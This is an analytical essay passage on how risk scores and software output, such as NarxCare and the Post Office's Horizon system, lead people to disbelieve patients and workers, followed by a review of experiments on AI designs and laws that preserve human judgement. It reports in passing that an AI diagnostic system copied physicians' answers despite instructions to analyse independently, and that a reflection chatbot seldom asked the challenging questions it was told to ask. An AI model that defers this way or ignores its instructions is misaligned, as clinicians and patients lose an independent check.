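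Seeing many doctors and pharmacies is another warning sign, because people who misuse opioids sometimes collect prescriptions from several places, but seriously ill people do too. Pozzi and Santoni de Sio cite a study by Delcher and colleagues in which 20% of the patients flagged for this pattern had cancer. The share of wrong flags could be higher or lower than 20%, because a patient with cancer can also misuse opioids, and some of the other patients may have had equally good reasons for seeing several doctors.

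According to Oliva, doctors who overrule a patient's high score and prescribe opioids risk legal liability and may lose their licence. Buonora and colleagues, who treat such patients, wrote in 2024 that fear of criminal liability could compromise the care they give. It is less clear how often this fear determines whether a doctor prescribes. UNC Media Hub's *Pain Patients Cry For Help Amid Opioid Crisis* describes a patient named Adams whose doctor said he could not prescribe pain medicine because the algorithm had identified her as at high risk of an overdose. In the same article Andrew Kolodny, a physician known for opposing liberal opioid prescribing, denies that fear of the authorities explains the fall in prescriptions and says he thinks doctors have recognised that they were making a terrible mistake. KevinMD's *Do prescription drug monitoring programs hurt more than they help* (2022)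 describes a physician who saw high overdose scores but dismissed them as "false flags" because she knew the patient's complicated history, and prescribed.

### When the score stands in for honesty

When an X-ray shows a broken bone, a doctor has little reason to doubt the patient's report of pain. But chronic pain often doesn't show up on a scan, so the patient's word may be the main evidence, and the doctor needs some way to decide whether to believe it. Fricker calls the signs people use to decide this markers of trustworthiness. In seventeenth-century England, being a gentleman was one such marker, though it had little to do with telling the truth.

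Pozzi argues that doctors wrongly treat the NarxCare score as a marker of this kind. The score rests on correlations across a population, and a doctor who applies it to one patient without considering his circumstances may be badly misled. The patient also loses the chance to tell the doctor things that only he knows. Pozzi accepts that a doctor who has good grounds for thinking a patient untrustworthy can disregard what he says without wronging him.

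Pozzi objects to judging a patient solely from what is true of many people. Rejecting any use of such evidence would rule out every diagnostic test, since they all rely on it. Under Pozzi's narrower objection, a doctor could still use the score as a first estimate and revise it once the patient has spoken.

Pozzi's stronger point is that a mistaken score is harder to correct than one doctor's prejudice. If a prejudiced doctor refuses someone pain relief, a colleague may notice and put it right. But the next doctor and the pharmacist can also see the score, and the patient has no obvious way to correct it, which Pozzi calls a "contestability vacuum". She also borrows the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson's idea that an institution can exclude people's testimony without anyone deciding to do so.

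The evidence that doctors use scores this way is too weak to support the argument. Pozzi cites interviews by Leichtling and colleagues, in which clinicians said they declined to prescribe to new patients with worrying database profiles unless the condition was acute and verifiable. Hildebran and colleagues found that clinicians often closed off communication with such patients. These studies date from 2014 to 2017 and concern prescription profiles in general, so they do not separate the effect of a computed score from the effect of the prescription list behind it. A doctor who reads that a new patient has been to six pharmacies in a month might become suspicious without seeing a score.

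### The exchange with Pozzi's critics

In *Testimonial injustice in medical machine learning: a perspective from psychiatry*, one of several commentaries in the same journal, Gillett (2023) objected that Pozzi risks presenting ordinary clinical practice as free of epistemic injustice, though psychiatry certainly isn't. He also saw little difference between being disbelieved because of a score and being disbelieved by a person.

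Pozzi answered in *Further remarks on testimonial injustice in medical machine learning* (2023). She accepted that doctors unfairly disbelieve patients even without software, and had herself cited research on racial prejudice in pain treatment. But she thought a score made this worse by spreading the same mistake across many encounters, hitting stigmatised groups hardest, and by making it harder for a doctor to act on her own grounds for trusting a patient. These effects change how many people suffer the wrong and how easily they can escape it. They don't make it a new kind of wrong, but that question may be less important.

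Another critic, Nguyen, thought that Pozzi had neglected automation bias, which he saw as the main problem. If he were right, training doctors to be more sceptical of software might solve it. Pozzi replied that even a sceptical doctor would find it very hard to go against the score, because the law requires doctors to observe its recommendations. She cites Oliva for this, but the claim looks too strong. Pozzi's original article says that the rules vary between states and that some require doctors to consult the database, which is much weaker than requiring them to follow a score. The physician in KevinMD's story reviewed the database "as required by law" and then prescribed. A milder claim would support Pozzi's argument almost as well, namely that a doctor who fears for her licence may give in to a score she is legally free to ignore. Hotline staff in Allegheny County similarly sent families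 for investigation because of a limit on overrides that may never have existed.

The remaining commentaries focus more on what to do. *Epistemic virtues of harnessing rigorous machine learning systems in ethically sensitive domains* (2023) treats rigorous systems as necessary but not sufficient for responsible use, because power relations and the law also matter. In *Ubuntu as a complementary perspective for addressing epistemic (in)justice*, Ferlito and De Proost (2023) point out that Pozzi acknowledges offering no solution, and that the debate has mostly stayed within Europe and North America. They draw on Ubuntu, a southern African idea that stresses people's close connections, to argue for community involvement and forward-looking responsibility. Involving communities might change which data go into a score, though it is hard to see how it would have helped Kathryn on the day of her discharge.

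### How patients' reasons get lost

Pozzi and Santoni de Sio later used the same case to ask who controls a medical AI system. They argue that people have meaningful control only if the whole arrangement, including the software, the staff and the rules, responds to the relevant reasons of the people involved. Having a doctor operate the system is not enough. They also describe three constraints that keep a patient's reasons out of the discussion and so prevent those reasons from having any influence.

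The *objectification constraint* is based on Fricker's idea of objectification, in which the patient is treated only as a source of data. Kathryn had information that bore on whether she should have opioids, but the score came up before she could give it. Under the *capacity constraint*, a patient whom doctors repeatedly dismiss may lose confidence and eventually become worse at explaining what is wrong with her, which is a patient's version of deskilling. Under the *self-silencing constraint*, she can still explain it well but chooses not to. The philosopher Kristie Dotson calls this testimonial smothering, in which a speaker limits her testimony to what she thinks the listener can take in. A patient might say yes or no to a list of symptoms and leave out a painful or intimate detail that the doctor needed.

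Self-silencing would be very hard to detect in a hospital's records, because a consultation in which the patient has given up looks like one in which she had nothing to add. A count of overrides misses unraised objections for the same reason. Pozzi and Santoni de Sio offer little evidence that NarxCare causes self-silencing. They infer from interviews in which clinicians reported cutting conversations short that patients could plausibly lose confidence or hold back. Researchers could test this by asking patients before an appointment what they plan to tell the doctor, then checking what they said.

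The constraints also matter less in some branches of medicine than in others. Pozzi and Santoni de Sio accept that a radiologist may be able to read a scan without the patient's account, and say they chose pain treatment because it depends on what the patient reports.

Their complaint that doctors, too, lose the use of their expertise rests partly on the law. Liability normally gives doctors a reason to take responsibility for a decision, but when software provides a score, it can lead them to avoid responsibility instead. A doctor who follows the software is legally safe and keeps her licence, even though her patient goes home in pain.

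### What better data would have done for Kathryn

A more accurate system would have helped her a great deal. If NarxCare had left out the pet's medication, her score might have been unremarkable and she might have received treatment. A more accurate system would also help a cancer patient whom the software flags for doctor shopping because her oncologist, surgeon and family doctor all write her prescriptions.

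Even if the score had been accurate, she would have had no way to dispute it. Pozzi cites reports that some patients did not know an automated system was involved in the decision to refuse them medication. Those patients could hardly have pointed out an error in it. *Why we should talk about institutional (dis)trustworthiness and medical machine learning* (2024) argues that opacity in medical institutions, as distinct from opacity in the software, can lead to new forms of testimonial injustice.

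Even a score that predicted overdoses perfectly would not show whether a patient was honest. Someone who takes a high dose of opioids for cancer and a sedative for sleep may be in real danger and completely truthful about her pain. A doctor who refuses to raise her dose may be acting well, but he wrongs her if he refuses because he takes a high score to mean that she is lying. Nor has a patient who leaves without a prescription necessarily been disbelieved, since the doctor may have believed everything she said and still thought the drug too dangerous.

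According to Oliva, the system's owners judge it effective if prescriptions fall, whatever happens to the patients who go without. By that measure, a patient who was telling the truth and turned to street drugs after being refused a prescription would count as a success rather than an error.

### The postmasters and Horizon

Horizon was accounting software that did not learn from data or make predictions, and people would not normally call it AI. Comparing it with NarxCare is still useful because in both cases people's accounts conflicted with a computer's output, and because courts and a public inquiry have established what happened with Horizon in far more detail.

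In 1999 the Post Office began installing Horizon, a system from a company that later became part of Fujitsu, in its branches. Self-employed postmasters ran most of the branches and entered their transactions, and Horizon calculated how much cash and stock each branch should have. If a branch had less, the Post Office generally demanded that the postmaster make up the difference, and often accused the postmaster of a crime. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that relied on Horizon's figures. The Post Office itself prosecuted about 700 of them.

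Lee Castleton, who ran a branch in Bridlington, repeatedly rang the helpline about shortfalls he could not explain. The Post Office sued him. He represented himself, and in 2007 the High Court ordered him to repay about £26,000. The judge held that because Castleton had signed the branch accounts, he had to show that they were wrong. He was also liable for the Post Office's legal costs of about £321,000, and he went bankrupt. Many other postmasters recalled the helpline telling them that nobody else was having problems, which led each to suppose that they were at fault.

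In December 2019, in a case brought by more than 500 postmasters, the High Court found that bugs in Horizon had created shortfalls many times. It also found that Fujitsu's staff could alter a branch's accounts without the postmaster knowing. The judge compared the Post Office's insistence that Horizon was reliable to maintaining that the earth is flat. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in 2021, and in 2024 Parliament took the very unusual step of quashing most of the rest by statute.

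Sir Wyn Williams, a retired judge, led the public inquiry. The first volume of his report, published in July 2025, covered the effects on victims and compensation, and left the question of blame to later volumes. He found that a number of Post Office employees knew, or at least should have known, that the original version of Horizon could make errors, while the organisation kept up what he called the "fiction" that Horizon's data was always accurate. He also found a real possibility that 13 people had killed themselves because of what happened to them.

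### The presumption that computers work

In English law, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 once required a prosecutor who relied on a computer record to show that the computer had been working properly. In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, recommended that Parliament repeal the section. The repeal took effect in 2000, as Horizon was spreading through the branches. That left an older common-law rule, developed for devices such as traffic lights, under which courts presume that a machine was working properly at the time unless there is evidence to the contrary.

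A defendant can rebut the rule by producing some evidence of a fault, and the prosecution must then prove that the computer was reliable. But a postmaster with an unexplained shortfall had little evidence beyond her own statement that she had not taken the money. The other side held the material that would have given the court grounds to doubt the system, because the logs of known faults belonged to Fujitsu.

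The Court of Appeal said that the Post Office had treated a shortfall on an unreliable system as if it were certainly a loss, and had proceeded as if the accused had to prove that no loss had occurred. The presumption that computers work correctly was only partly to blame. The Post Office also failed in its existing duty as a prosecutor to disclose evidence that might help the defence. Many defendants pleaded guilty, so no court tested the evidence against them. Jo Hamilton, who ran a village shop and post office in Hampshire, admitted false accounting after the Post Office agreed to drop a charge of theft. A different rule of evidence would have helped her only if it had changed the advice she got before she pleaded.

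Reform has been slow. In *Recommendations for the probity of computer evidence* (2021), a group of lawyers and computer scientists led by Paul Marshall proposed that anyone who relies on computer evidence should have to disclose the system's known errors and how its owners deal with them. The Ministry of Justice ran a call for evidence on changing the presumption from January to April 2025. It hoped to separate records that software generates, such as Horizon's accounts, from ordinary digital material such as text messages and photographs, since prosecutors can't call a witness to vouch for every phone. As of October 2026, no replacement for the presumption appears to have come into force, so the defendant still has to raise a doubt first.

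### How accuracy can make innocent people harder to believe

Most of these prosecutions would never have begun without the bugs in Horizon. The case is therefore mainly about errors, and anyone who cites it as proof of a separate epistemic harm has to show what harm would have remained without them.

Suppose that 10,000 branches each produce one set of accounts a week, and that in one set out of every 5,000 the software reports a serious shortfall that doesn't exist. The software is right 99.98% of the time, but it still creates 104 false shortfalls a year. If theft causes another 104, and we ignore honest mistakes at the counter, half of the postmasters with a shortfall are innocent. The software's overall accuracy is therefore a poor reason to presume that a particular shortfall is real.

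Suppose engineers then remove nine-tenths of the faults. The number of false shortfalls drops to about ten a year, which spares more than 90 people a terrible experience. But the innocent now make up only 9% of the postmasters with a shortfall, so when one of these postmasters says "I didn't take it", an investigator has much better reason than before to think that she did. The nurse in the thousand-patient example had the same problem when the system she worked with improved from 90% to 98%.

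The people whom a good system still gets wrong depend more than anyone on having stronger evidence than their word. They need to see the transaction log and the list of known faults, or to reach someone on the helpline who will investigate. Castleton repeatedly asked for help and got none that was useful. The Post Office would have treated him badly even if the shortfall had been his own mistake, because it owed him a proper answer before it took him to court.

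### Whether anyone was prejudiced

Nielsen, Nordgaard and Henriksen (2025), in *Fundamental issues in epistemic injustice in healthcare*, are sceptical about much of the literature to which Pozzi's argument belongs. They discuss healthcare in general rather than AI, but most of what they say applies here.

Nielsen and colleagues object that many well-known examples don't meet Fricker's definition, because nothing in them points to prejudice about the speaker's identity. For instance, the consultant who disbelieved the Soviet leader's relative was wrong, but perhaps only unlucky. In another example, a doctor stitching a woman's wounds after childbirth ignores her first complaint of pain, then tells her that he is nearly finished and she needs no anaesthetic. Havi Carel and Ian James Kidd, two philosophers who brought Fricker's ideas into medicine, present this as a failure to take her seriously.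 Nielsen and colleagues reply that if only one stitch remained, injecting an anaesthetic would have hurt her more than finishing, so the doctor may have believed her but explained himself badly. They add that doctors have to disregard some of what patients say as medically irrelevant, and that illness can make a patient's account less reliable.

Kathryn's case is open to the same doubt, because the published accounts don't say what her doctor thought of her. Pozzi can point to the stigma of drug misuse, which may affect how a doctor sees anyone who asks for opioids, and to inputs such as criminal records that carry older prejudices into the score. But Fricker's definition requires the hearer to be prejudiced, and a doctor who believed the score for lack of time might not be. Pozzi, following Anderson, calls the result a structural injustice, but this uses the concept for something Fricker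 did not design it for. The argument over whether an overruled worker has suffered an injustice or only a harm is much the same.

There is some sign of prejudice in the Post Office case. A freedom-of-information request in 2023 revealed a guide for its fraud investigators that sorted suspects by race, in language for which the Post Office apologised. That does not prove that race decided whom the investigators believed. They disbelieved postmasters of every background, usually because of a figure the computer displayed.

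Horizon also shows that disbelieving people can seriously wrong them as knowers, whether or not identity prejudice is involved. Employees of the Post Office knew or should have known that the system made errors, yet the organisation went on treating postmasters' denials as worthless. Sceptics such as Nielsen and colleagues, who follow Fricker, therefore cannot be right in general that a mistaken disbelief is ethically blameless as long as identity prejudice plays no part in it. If "testimonial injustice" is too narrow a term for what happened to the postmasters, we need another.

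Nielsen and colleagues' empirical complaint is harder to answer. They could not find any study that measured how common epistemic injustice is in any medical setting. The field relies on cases, and later papers often claim the problem is widespread by citing the founding papers, whose authors had admitted they had no data. There is also no agreed test for recognising an instance. Some cases rest only on an observer's description and others only on the patient's complaint, and nobody has said what to do when the two conflict. Nielsen and colleagues think researchers should record the patient's experience and also measure the doctor's biases. They concede this will be difficult, since people are usually unaware of their prejudices.

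### What people say about being believed by machines

Townsend, Hodge and colleagues (2025), in *Cautious optimism*, asked 20 people in the United Kingdom about medical AI, 17 of whom identified with at least one minority or marginalised group. As an example, they described DAISY, an experimental system that asks emergency patients about their symptoms, measures their vital signs and suggests a diagnosis for a clinician to approve.

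Several participants worried that a machine would not believe them. "I am very worried that the system will find my stories less credible," one said. Others expected it to dismiss them because of an accent or imperfect English, and one thought it would be harder to argue their case with a robot than with a human. Many of these fears came from experiences with human staff. Participants said doctors had ignored what they said about stress, or had not taken them seriously because of their youth or gender.

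For that reason, some of them hoped that AI would be an improvement. The participant who had been disbelieved when young expected a robotic system to do better. Another thought AI could correct doctors' habit of discounting women's symptoms, provided nobody trained the same bias into it. Two thought a machine might be less judgemental, and one of them kept certain things from human doctors for fear of being judged. Pozzi and Santoni de Sio predict that AI will make patients hold back, but it could lead a patient like this one to say more.

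The participants knew the system only from a description, so their expectations don't show what happens when a real score contradicts a real patient. Townsend and colleagues chose people with a higher than usual risk of exclusion and drew their themes partly from existing theory, so it is not surprising that epistemic injustice is one of the themes. They don't report how many participants raised it. Fifteen of the 20 named equitable access as a significant concern, and 11 named accuracy. Most participants seem to have been more concerned about whether they would get to use the system and whether it would work.

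Haines and colleagues studied people's experiences more directly in 2022 by analysing what callers to an Australian medicines helpline said about prescription monitoring. But monitoring programmes do not always compute a score, and people who call a helpline are more likely than others to have a problem.

The postmasters have given much fuller accounts, both to the inquiry and to researchers. In *The Post Office scandal in the United Kingdom* (2024), Growns, Kukucka and colleagues surveyed 101 people whom the Post Office had wrongly accused or the courts had wrongly convicted. About two-thirds had symptoms of post-traumatic stress serious enough to concern a clinician, and about 60% had symptoms of depression that serious. No one can tell how much of this came from being disbelieved and how much from losing a business, a home or a good name. The people most affected may also have been more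 willing than others to answer, or less willing, so these percentages could be too high or too low.

### What chosen cases can prove

Horizon alone shows, about as conclusively as any case could, that people have been disbelieved because of a computer's output. Courts have established that the system was unreliable, that people told the truth about it, and that an organisation with the means to check refused to believe them. Kathryn's case is weaker because it rests on one journalist's report, without her doctor's account. It still makes it reasonable to think that a patient can lose credibility because of a score, and it shows how this can happen.

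We can't tell from these two cases how often this happens, or assume that there are many more like them. They came to light because the people involved could eventually prove that they were right. Kathryn found an animal's medication in her record, and the postmasters had a court examine the software. A man with back pain that no scan can detect may never be able to prove it, so cases like his will be missing. Cases where the computer was right will also be missing, because journalists have little reason to write about a patient whose high score alerted a doctor to a real danger, or about a shortfall that turned out to be an ordinary theft. Nobody knows which group of missing cases is larger.

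To find out, researchers would have to start from a random sample of scores instead of from complaints. They would record what each patient said, whether the doctor believed it before and after seeing the score, and, as far as possible, whether it was true. It may be impossible to establish whether a patient's report of pain was true.

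## Tests of designs and rules that protect human judgement

Kathryn and the Horizon postmasters could not effectively challenge a computer's output before somebody acted on it. Malone and colleagues propose a workplace design called adversarial collaboration, in which the expert makes the decision and the AI system challenges the expert.

### How adversarial collaboration would work

The name comes from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who used it for scientists with opposing views who design a study together. Those scientists are equals, but in the version Malone and colleagues propose, the human makes the first and last recommendations and the AI system makes none. The system can look for evidence against the human's decision, offer other explanations for the evidence the human relied on, or make the best case for a different answer.

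Suppose a radiologist sees a shadow on a chest X-ray. She writes that it is probably pneumonia, because the patient has a cough, and recommends antibiotics and another X-ray in six weeks. An ordinary diagnostic program would display its own answer, such as an 80% chance of cancer. Under adversarial collaboration, the program starts from her diagnosis and reasons. It lists two findings that count against pneumonia, the lack of fever and a normal white-cell count, and adds that a tumour can also cause a cough. She looks up an X-ray from eight months ago and finds a smaller shadow in the same place. Pneumonia is unlikely to last that long, so she orders a CT scan. She can have the program challenge the new plan in the same way, and when she is satisfied, she signs the report and takes responsibility for it. If the old X-ray had been clear, she might have kept her first diagnosis and written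 down why.

Malone and colleagues think this removes the competition for trust, because the patient gets one joint recommendation and doesn't have to choose between the doctor and the program. They also expect the recommendation to be better. However, in the breast-screening study they cite as a partial precedent, software settled the scans it was confident about and passed the rest to radiologists, which is closer to dividing the work than to arguing about it. They add that an expert may sometimes have to tell the patient about the counter-evidence. Here, the radiologist might have to explain why she first thought of pneumonia and what changed her mind.

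### What the design could cost

One objection to withholding an AI's answer from clinicians is that patients may die when that answer is better than the clinicians' own. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, clinicians working on difficult kidney cases included the right diagnosis among their top three 37.2% of the time without AI and 57.5% of the time with it, while GPT-5 alone did so 77.1% of the time. The clinicians with AI had seen the model's suggestions and still scored about 20 percentage points lower than the model, so showing people a good answer doesn't ensure that they use it.

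Malone and colleagues illustrate the design with an X-ray, but they would hesitate to use it in such a case because they put accuracy first when a tumour is possible. The design fits better where little is at stake for the public, or where the worker knows things that the system doesn't.

Withholding the verdict may also be impossible, because a program that objects only when it would have given a different answer reveals its disagreement by objecting. In the thousand-patient example, where a nurse is right 80% of the time and a system 90%, the nurse could infer from such an objection that she had a 69% chance of being wrong. A program that objected every time would not reveal its verdict, but four in five of its objections would be to correct answers.

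An expert who faces objections all day could start to doubt herself. *Beyond the Recommender* (2026) predicts that an AI system that challenges managers will make them consider more information but also increase their mental workload. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) found some evidence of harm from a different kind of pressure, in a chatbot from a randomised trial of guided reflection. The chatbot's script required a decision at each step, so it asked again when people hesitated. People who faced more of these demands had more doubts afterwards, while those who answered the same questions in a journal were not harmed. The chatbot demanded decisions rather than offering counter-evidence, but a radiologist who had to defend every reading might react similarly.

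Other experts might give in. In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026), participants judged two moral dilemmas and read a language model's counterarguments after each judgement. About 32% reversed their judgement in one dilemma and 37% in the other. The study did not test counterarguments from a human for comparison, and changing one's mind after a good argument is not a failure of judgement. But an expert who gives in because an objection is well written loses some of the independence that the design is meant to protect, even though she keeps her authority.

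### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

Adversarial collaboration requires the person to judge first. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) tested this step on its own by giving 70 US physicians up to six diagnostic cases and a customised version of GPT-4. One group could use GPT-4 from the start. The other group wrote their own answers first, then received the system's analysis, a summary of where it agreed with their answers, and criticisms of both.

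The physicians who judged first scored 75% on their initial answers and 82% after seeing the analysis. Those who had the AI from the start scored 85%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But the group that had the AI from the start scored 8.9 percentage points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient. Judging first added about a minute to cases that took roughly 11 minutes, a difference that was significant only after the researchers excluded people who had not followed the instructions. Over-reliance seems to have been limited, since among physicians who judged first, scores for the diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after they saw the analysis and fell in 12. Nearly everyone in both groups said they would use the tool at work, although the researchers did not ask who felt in control.

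The physicians also influenced the AI system. It was instructed to analyse each case independently before considering the physician's answers, but in 48% of a sample of cases where the physician had gone first, its list contained all three of the physician's diagnoses. When physicians' first answers were compared with lists the system had produced without seeing any physician's answers, the figure was 3%. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) describes the same problem in its title.

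A program that gives a second opinion is a poor safeguard if it copies the physician's answer. Developers could prevent copying by making the program finish its analysis before it receives that answer. This is harder in adversarial collaboration, because the program must receive the position it is meant to argue against. The reflection chatbot had a related fault, in that it was instructed to ask gently challenging questions but almost never did.

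Newer work also gives little reason to expect that judging before seeing AI output improves accuracy. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), doctors improved substantially with AI whether they diagnosed before seeing its suggestions or worked alongside it. Accuracy was comparable, and those who worked alongside it sometimes did better. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* cites a meta-analysis of 52 studies in which considering AI output alongside the clinician's own assessment outperformed a sequential hand-off.

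People who form an independent view first can still move towards the AI system's answer. According to *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts' final estimates of tumour content fell on average about halfway between their own independent estimate and the system's. They shifted towards the system whether or not this made them more accurate.

The case for having experts judge before they see AI output is stronger when the concern is how others see the expert. In *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, Schaffernak, Cecil and colleagues (2026) asked members of the German public to imagine being patients at four eye consultations. In the first experiment, with 489 people, trust in the decisions averaged 5.00 out of 7 when an AI system suggested a diagnosis to the doctor, and 5.37 when it only highlighted features of the image. In the second, with 570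 people, suggested diagnoses lowered trust when the doctor looked at the images and the AI output together, but made no significant difference when the doctor assessed the images first. Ratings of the doctor's trustworthiness followed the same pattern.

The visits were imagined, and willingness to follow the advice did not differ significantly. But the result fits the experiment in which mock jurors were more lenient towards a radiologist who had read the scan before seeing the AI finding. A doctor who wants to keep her credibility may have good reason to form her own judgement before seeing the AI's, even if doing so doesn't make her more accurate.

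### An AI devil's advocate

A devil's advocate argues against a group's preferred option whether or not it is wrong. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) gave this role to a language model in an experiment with 414 people in groups of three. Each group used text chat to choose the best of three job candidates. Every member had some information that the others lacked, and what each member saw pointed to a different candidate, so they had to share information to find the right one. The model was not given the answer. It summarised the discussion, encouraged quiet members to speak, and suggested an alternative when a group seemed to be agreeing too soon.

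With the model, 56.5% of groups chose correctly, compared with 32.6% without it. The result was the same whether the model wrote to the whole group or to each member privately, but people found it more usable when it wrote to the whole group. Groups exchanged similar numbers of messages with and without the model, so it probably didn't slow them down much. Since the model gave no verdict, the experiment could not measure over-reliance in the usual sense.

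The improvement is impressive but hard to credit to the devil's advocate, because the same groups also received the summaries and encouragement. Some of the gain may also come from agreement rather than better judgement. A group counted as correct only if all three members chose the right candidate, so a group with two correct members counted as wrong, and groups with the model were much more likely to vote unanimously.

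The experiment also differs from adversarial collaboration because nobody had to explain and defend their reasoning to the model. *Understanding the Effects of AI-Assisted Critical Thinking on Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) similarly argues that most designs of this kind encourage people to think about the AI system's output but give little help with their own reasoning. It studies AI that critiques the person's reasoning, which is closer to what Malone and colleagues have in mind.

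### Evidence without a recommendation

The computer scientist Tim Miller has proposed a design called evaluative AI. *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI* (Yin, Miller and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a system that presents the evidence for and against competing hypotheses without recommending one. In the X-ray case, the radiologist would see the arguments for and against both pneumonia and a tumour, whichever she favoured.

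In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) compared this approach with ordinary recommendations. Their 290 participants judged whether a given theme was present in sets of 16 words. Some had no help, some received a recommendation from a system that was right 70% of the time, and some explored the evidence without a recommendation. Other groups received a recommendation with an explanation or with alternatives to explore.

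Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. People who explored the evidence on their own took 48.5 seconds per judgement, compared with 28.9 seconds for those who received only a recommendation. Benk and Miller were more interested in how much evidence people wanted before they said yes, which they measured with

$$c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[Z(H) + Z(F)]$$

Here, *H* is the share of real themes that a person detects, and *F* is the share of absent themes that she wrongly accepts. *Z* converts each share into a position on a bell curve. A person who detects half of the real themes and accepts 10% of the absent ones has a *c* of 0.64. One who detects 75% and accepts 25% has a *c* of zero, so she needs less evidence than the first person to accept a theme.

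A recommendation lowered the decision threshold, *c*, by 0.19 compared with no help, and a recommendation with an explanation lowered it by 0.34. Help without a recommendation lowered it by 0.09, which could be due to chance. Benk and Miller call the shift a "hidden bias" because it changes the kinds of mistakes people make but not how many they make. In a police investigation, a lower threshold would mean more false accusations.

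The evidence that withholding the recommendation made the difference is fairly weak. The gap between 0.19 and 0.09 is less than twice its likely standard error. Unaided participants were also very cautious, so needing a little less evidence may have done no harm. Benk and Miller say that experts are as susceptible as novices, but their experts were members of the public who knew more than other participants about the puzzle's subject matter.

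*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) found that experts did not benefit from a less directive design. In the experiment, 228 US critical care physicians chose treatments for complex sepsis cases. The AI system gave them a single recommendation, two or three options to consider, or a list of options to avoid. A panel of sepsis experts had already rated every possible treatment.

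| Advice | Best treatment chosen | Result of always following the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | – |
| One recommendation | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

No form of advice made physicians' decisions significantly better or worse than they were without advice, but a single recommendation led to significantly better decisions than a list of options to avoid. This was true even though the recommended treatment was usually not the best one. Physicians who received a poor recommendation often chose a similar treatment, for example one with slightly more or less fluid, and these choices were usually much better than treatments that differed more from the recommendation.

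Sivaraman and colleagues suggest that a single recommendation prompted physicians to reconsider the case, while several options took up their attention. One physician spent more time thinking because "I felt like someone else was watching over me judging my decision." That may be good for patients, but it doesn't sound as if the physician felt more in control. Offering options also differs somewhat from evaluative AI, which mainly presents evidence for and against each hypothesis. Still, the result counts against the assumption that experts think more independently when a system withholds its answer, since a definite answer can also give them a position to argue against.

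### Prompts that make people stop and think

Researchers call steps that make people think before they accept advice "cognitive forcing". Examples include having people judge first, adding a delay or asking a question about the advice. According to *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026), Buçinca and colleagues found that such steps reduced over-reliance but often lowered usability and satisfaction. *First Impressions* (2026) cites an experiment by Li and colleagues on predicting diabetes, in which explanations combined with guided reflection reduced over-reliance and improved accuracy.

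The choice of question may affect how much people over-rely on AI. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) compared prompts, including questions about assumptions and what-if questions, for people checking an AI system's plans and drafts for writing tasks. Only some of the differences in over-reliance remained significant after statistical correction. The more recent trial of the reflection chatbot suggests that a badly designed prompt can leave people less sure of themselves.

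People also need a reason to make the effort. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) reports an experiment with 180 participants in which changing the incentive scheme significantly reduced over-reliance. If a hospital asks a nurse to reflect on each alert but questions her whenever she overrides one, it probably gives her an incentive to accept alerts without reflecting.

### What the experiments did not measure

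None of these experiments asked colleagues or managers whether the design an expert worked with changed their opinion of her. Schaffernak and colleagues come closest, but they asked members of the public about a fictional doctor. Data on the expert's own experience mostly concern usability, workload or enjoyment, and an expert can enjoy using a tool that leaves her little control.

The tests also leave out retained skill. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026) points out that researchers have mostly studied AI-assisted decisions in single sessions. A clinician who carefully reviews AI-suggested diagnoses may do well in that session but not develop the reasoning she would need to practise without AI. Making her own diagnosis before seeing the AI's should help because it gives her practice, but that is a guess until somebody tests the same people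 unaided months or years later.

The experiments also don't show whether workplaces would treat workers equally. The two with practising clinicians that report the most detail, by Everett and colleagues and by Sivaraman and colleagues, tested only physicians. A hospital could let its doctors argue with an AI system and still make its nurses obey an alert. Both policies could improve accuracy without addressing the complaint of the nurse in Malone and colleagues' example.

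### Laws on human oversight

An employer can drop a design that becomes inconvenient unless the law requires it. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output, override it in any given case and stop the system. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

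These duties were due to apply from August 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law moved them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date is for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring and firing, public benefits, emergency triage and the courts, and the later one is for AI in products already covered by EU safety rules, which probably include much diagnostic software.

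A human signature alone would not satisfy these articles. A clerk who approves 200 scores an hour, with no training and no power to refuse, is not overseeing the system in the Act's sense. The Act requires that somebody be able to override the system, but that person doesn't have to be the nurse at the bedside. A hospital with a rule like the one Melissa Beebe worked under could arguably comply by naming the physician as overseer. Article 14 also doesn't expressly protect overseers from discipline or extra paperwork for using their authority.

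Pozzi and Santoni de Sio set a higher standard in their philosophical account of meaningful control. They want at least one person, and ideally more, to understand what the system can do and to recognise her own moral responsibility for how it behaves. A signature can make a person legally responsible even if she does neither.

Europe's data protection law, the GDPR, does more for decision subjects. Article 22 restricts decisions with legal or similarly serious effects that are based solely on automated processing. When a contract or a person's consent makes such a decision lawful, the person still has the right to obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the result. In the SCHUFA case of December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score can count as an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it, so Article 22 can apply even when a loan officer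 signs off on the loan decision.

California's 2026 ban on firing decisions made by AI alone protects workers as decision subjects. Its value depends heavily on what "alone" means, since a manager who approves every recommendation unread has technically taken part. An earlier California bill, SB 7, which the governor vetoed in October 2025, offered one way to close this gap. If an employer relied mainly on a system's output to dismiss someone, the bill would have required a human reviewer to consider other relevant information, such as evaluations and the employee's own work, rather than simply sign off.

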